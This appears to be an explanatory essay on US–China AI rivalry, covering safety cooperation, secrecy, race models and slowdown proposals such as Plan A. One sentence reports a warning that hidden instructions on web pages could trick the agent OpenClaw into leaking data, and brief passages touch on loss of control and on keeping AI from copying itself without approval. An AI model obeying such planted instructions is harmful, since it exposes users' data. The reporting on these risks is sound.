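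Before one of the Trump–Xi summits, McGuire argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. McGuire, who works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. Some evidence supports him. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September 2026 proposal for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering", Lee reports. The Chinese government also wants adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 90% by 2030.

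Chinese companies publish little about their safety tests. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked at 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers since 2021 and found published safety results for only 31 (3.6%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results published by launch. These figures probably make the companies look worse than they are, because the count includes years when few developers anywhere published such tests. Companies may also test in private, as DeepSeek reportedly does for frontier risks, but people abroad can't rely on results they can't see.

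Some Chinese labs have recently done more on safety. Concordia AI has noted Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3, ByteDance's new safety department, and Moonshot's attempt to limit the hacking ability of its Kimi model.

Chinese regulators have mostly acted on immediate problems. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the authorities were building a safety benchmark for concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the national cybersecurity response team had warned in March that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the AI agent OpenClaw into leaking data. The internet regulator's latest framework, however, recognises loss of control and AI-assisted biological risks. Beijing may also restrict foreign access to Chinese open models, but a contributor to DigiChina's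 *Forum* could not tell whether the motive was safety or keeping Chinese know-how at home.

This record gives little reason to think Beijing would slow its own AI development for fear of losing control of it. The record is more promising for the London programme, because China would gain from stopping criminals and terrorists whether or not its leaders mean what they say about superintelligence.

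### Which research rivals can share

Joint research could unintentionally help a rival, even if both countries want to cooperate. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks. The work could advance the most capable AI everywhere, help the rival more than one's own country, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opening to do harm, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software. The paper compares these risks across four areas of research. The team takes the dangers seriously, though it is hardly neutral about dialogue, since Siddiqui works at the Safe AI Forum and Bengio is a co-author.

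| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Unlikely for most methods | Avoidable by checking only agreed claims | Possible, especially about hardware and data centres | A hidden flaw could let a country fake compliance |
| Shared protocols | Very unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable by choice of topic | No access to AI systems, but states can bend standards their way |
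| Infrastructure | Possible, since tools have many uses | Possible, but easier to notice on a shared system | Depends on what it builds on | Misuse of computing power, or tampering |
| Evaluations | Unlikely directly | Serious for methods that draw out a model's full abilities | Serious for topics such as cyberattacks | Serious if testers get access to models |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification still has risks. For example, an inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also see how its owner guards it. The Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar problem by letting countries fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The two countries could make hidden flaws in verification software easier to find by developing it in the open and paying outsiders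 to look.

The incident channel that Trump and Xi approved in September needs a shared definition of an "AI incident", which is an easy case for dialogue. Writing one doesn't teach anyone how to build a stronger model, and the two countries can draw on what both already know without describing secret incidents or opening their systems to each other. The remaining danger is political, since China could press for a definition that covers embarrassing answers about Taiwan.

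A joint test of whether a new model could attack a power grid is much harder. Testers have to draw out the model's best performance, and the tricks they use can directly improve a product. One such trick was telling a model to "think step by step", which developers later built into some reasoning models. A realistic test would also reveal how the grid works and where it is weak. The foreign testers would need close access to the model, and a good score would show a hostile developer what to aim for. The London scientists avoided most of these problems by asking each leading country to build its own capacity for such tests. The countries could still work together on making tests reliable, for instance by detecting when a model has already seen the questions in training.

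In the early 1960s, the US shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons. Bucknall and colleagues think a country could likewise share a technique that kept AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval, as long as doing so revealed no commercial or military secrets.

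## Does keeping research secret make AI safer?

In arguing for secrecy, Aschenbrenner assumes that American developers would use the lead it protected to work on safety. His critics doubt this and argue that secrecy also keeps outsiders from judging what the labs are doing.

### Would developers spend a lead on safety?

The closest thing to a test of Aschenbrenner's assumption came on November 30, 2026, when Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a vast body of text. Anthropic mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend), according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). So part of the delay was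 for the kind of security Aschenbrenner had asked for.

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China. But Anthropic's other research continued. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model suggests the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of just 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway,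 which outsiders can't check.

Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the intelligence explosion. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay full automation by about two months. These estimates are very uncertain, and they come from a group that wants a far longer slowdown.

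Anthropic has shown that a company in a close race will give up something for safety, though much less than the six-month stop Aschenbrenner had in mind. A longer American lead over China might not change that, because Anthropic would still be competing with OpenAI and Google. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. American labs could use a national lead for safety only if they slowed down together. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that some ways of doing so are legally difficult and would need the government's support.

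Amodei opposes a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei also thinks the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

His own figures make this difficult. In September he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but a lead of 6 to 12 months is too short for a delay of a year or two unless China also slows down or export controls lengthen the lead. Lifland thinks many years are needed, so he considers a deal with China almost essential.

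Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, believes that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the US would slow China too, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of his interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. If he's right, the US would lose less of its lead by taking precautions than it might seem. Better secrecy would weaken this effect, however, because Chinese labs that couldn't copy American methods would be slowed less by an American slowdown.

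### Does knowing a rival's position calm a race?

Secrecy also hides how far each competitor has got, and a simple mathematical model suggests that this could make a race safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow a team down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

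Suppose that enmity is 1, µ is 2, and two teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.2. If each team knows only its own capability, its best strategy is to set its safety at half its capability. The stronger team then chooses a safety level of 0.8 and wins with a score (capability minus safety) of 0.8 to 0.6, with a 20% risk of disaster.

Now suppose both capabilities are public. The weaker team can see that it will lose unless it cuts precautions, and since it considers losing as bad as a disaster, it has no reason to keep any. Without them it would score 1.2. The stronger team has to cut its safety to 0.4 to avoid losing, and the risk of disaster rises to 60%.

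Openness can also reduce the risk. If the weaker team's capability were only 0.5, the stronger team could see that it would win even with full precautions, and the risk would fall from 20% to zero.

The table gives the average risk of disaster over all the capabilities two teams could have, worked out from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Setting | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
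|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, full openness is the most dangerous case. In the second row, where the teams are less hostile and cutting corners matters more relative to skill, openness is safer than private knowledge. Total ignorance is safest in both rows, but a real lab knows a lot about its own abilities.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so a higher score only improves a country's chances. How much it improves them depends on how "decisive" the race is. They found that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains a country little, even against a close rival.

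In one example, the order of the two cases reverses at a decisiveness of 6. At that level, a country that scores 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time, and one that scores 0.5 higher wins about 95%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of private knowledge with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the US learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the US had more than 1,000. Public knowledge can also set off a race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed Americans that a close rival had overtaken them, and the space race followed. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence that it is right.

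Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive. If he's right, the US and China are in the kind of race where seeing each other's progress is most dangerous, at least without an agreement to restrain them.

Rivals that agreed to limit their pace would have a strong reason to want more visibility into each other's work. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models such an agreement between AI firms. A firm that can keep new capabilities in-house for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements require.

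All these results are about knowing who is ahead, and they give no reason to hide safety methods. A lab that publishes a better test for deception reveals little about how close it is to superintelligence, and its rivals can then find dangerous flaws more easily.

### What secrecy hides at home

A lab that hides its research from China usually hides it from the American public too. In a 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo argued that this secrecy would make two disasters more likely. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do virtually all the intellectual work people do.) One is loss of control, because only the company's few safety researchers would be able to study the system, and outside experts couldn't catch their mistakes. The other is a seizure of power, because nobody outside would know whose goals the company had trained its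 AI to serve.

The experience of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, supports the first worry. In 2026 METR assessed the risk that AI companies could lose control of their systems, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part voluntarily. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes in *Total research transparency would be nice* how hard it was to get facts from the companies. Evaluators had to justify every question in advance by its connection to misalignment risk. They could ask whether a model was built to reason in a form people can't read, and all four companies said theirs weren't. But the evaluators couldn't make an open-ended request such as "describe your training process in detail", which might have revealed a danger nobody had thought of.

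Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they wanted. For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss everything that went into the report. One employee spent three weeks testing from inside a company and could not tell his manager what he was finding.

Labs could fix some of this without revealing anything to China. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, and Amodei wants the law to require this of every frontier company. Evaluators could pass the same security checks as staff, so even the locked-down labs Aschenbrenner proposes could admit them. But they would still be a small group, and would need permission to discuss much of what they saw with other scientists.

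### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project would remove that restriction altogether. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe Plan A, a future in which the US and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They recommend this future but do not predict it. Its best-known element is total research transparency, which roughly means that anyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code, model designs and experimental results, and could run the same experiments. If one country disliked something the other was doing, they would discuss it and perhaps ban it.

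Kokotajlo and colleagues' Plan A would keep model weights closed, and even researchers could not look at them directly. Customers' conversations and a small amount of other sensitive information would also remain private. Aschenbrenner's programme would likewise protect weights from theft, but it would also keep algorithmic secrets hidden, whereas Plan A would make them public.

Each country would regulate its own companies, and both could check the results. Researchers at rival companies would do part of the checking, because openness would let them read the code and notice a banned method. The countries would also have to make sure that nobody was training powerful models in secret. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan's backers estimate that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare to each other. The backers put the initial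 cost of verification hardware at a few billion dollars, and expect it to add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Engineers still have to develop and test much of this equipment.

The plan also tries to limit the danger if the deal fails. Computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, so a new race would begin with far more chips than the old one. To prevent this, the two countries would destroy the data centres built since the deal if it collapsed. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

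Openness would erase much of the US lead. American companies would lose trade secrets worth enormous sums, and dozens of companies around the world would catch up. Kokotajlo sees this as an advantage because he fears a world in which a few chief executives or one president controls the most powerful AI. China may also require the US to give up some of its lead as part of any deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. This conflicts with Aschenbrenner's view that the US should offer terms only after it has clearly won.

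*The IAEA Solution*, another formal model of technology races, gives some support to a bargain in which the lagging country gives up a dangerous technology and the leading country shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, however, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is neither too wide nor too narrow.

One objection to Plan A is that a secret project could copy the world's best algorithms and would then need only chips. Kokotajlo answers that a covert project running on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones, which would have nearly all the computing power. Some advances are also hard to copy from a description, such as huge collections of training tasks or software designed for particular chips. And companies would have less reason to look for powerful new algorithms if they couldn't keep them secret.

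This answer is more convincing while the open projects are advancing. In the scenario, they pause for several years in the mid-2030s, once AI can outperform top human experts, but a covert project would continue. If someone published a method that needed only a small fraction of today's computing power, even a modest hidden data centre could become dangerous. Governments could blow up data centres if the deal collapsed, but they couldn't make a published algorithm secret again.

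The non-profit MIRI would deal with that danger by stopping the research. Its November 2025 proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also relies on a coalition led by the US and China, which would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips. But the coalition would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify, so a covert project would have fewer new ideas to use. Governments would have to monitor what scientists work on, and a small group doing theoretical work is much harder to find than a data centre.

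The two groups' positions overlap. Lifland names both plans as examples of a slowdown deal worth negotiating. If China refused any deal and seemed determined to race, he would have the US proceed as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. That fallback has much in common with Aschenbrenner's strategy. The AI Futures Project wants to open frontier research to China as part of a verified agreement, but its members put the chance of anything like Plan A at only 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo estimates a 15% chance of total catastrophe even with the plan in place.

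### Does talk of a race create one?

Some critics think Americans who describe AI as a race with China make such agreements less likely. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on dangerous AI, argued in *Panda vs. Eagle* that cooperation would serve American interests much better than an adversarial strategy. In November 2024, just after a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI, the journalist Garrison Lovely posted *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He saw little evidence that China was running such a programme.

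The criticism now extends to Anthropic. In May 2026, the company published two scenarios for 2028, including one in which the US has a commanding lead. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese technology, compared Anthropic's certainty about the competition to religious dogma.

Race framing can do harm by giving officials and companies an argument against regulation at home. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the Trump administration already uses this argument. Race framing also makes offers of cooperation look insincere. Amodei's September essay asked for coordination with China, but it also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Beijing treated the plan as a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).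 The chip controls made the plan easy for Chinese officials to reject, though they might have rejected it anyway.

Defenders of the race framing reply that the competition would exist even if Americans stopped calling it a race. Chinese labs have built models close to the American frontier, and the two governments are already fighting over chips. American companies also race one another, and would have reason to hurry even if China had no AI industry.

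Race framing could make the competition more dangerous even if it didn't cause it, so the critics don't need to show that it did. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, greater enmity raises the risk even when the teams' abilities stay the same. With two teams, public capabilities and µ at 1, the risk of disaster is 42% at an enmity of 0.5 and 67% at 1. Nobody has measured how much race framing increases enmity between real governments.

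Secrecy can also lead people to build something they otherwise would not. Fear of a German bomb drove the early American nuclear effort, but Germany never came close to building one. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's later remark that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". Einstein had no way to find out in time. The American scientists' fear was reasonable given what they knew, and milder language would not have helped them learn what was happening in German laboratories.
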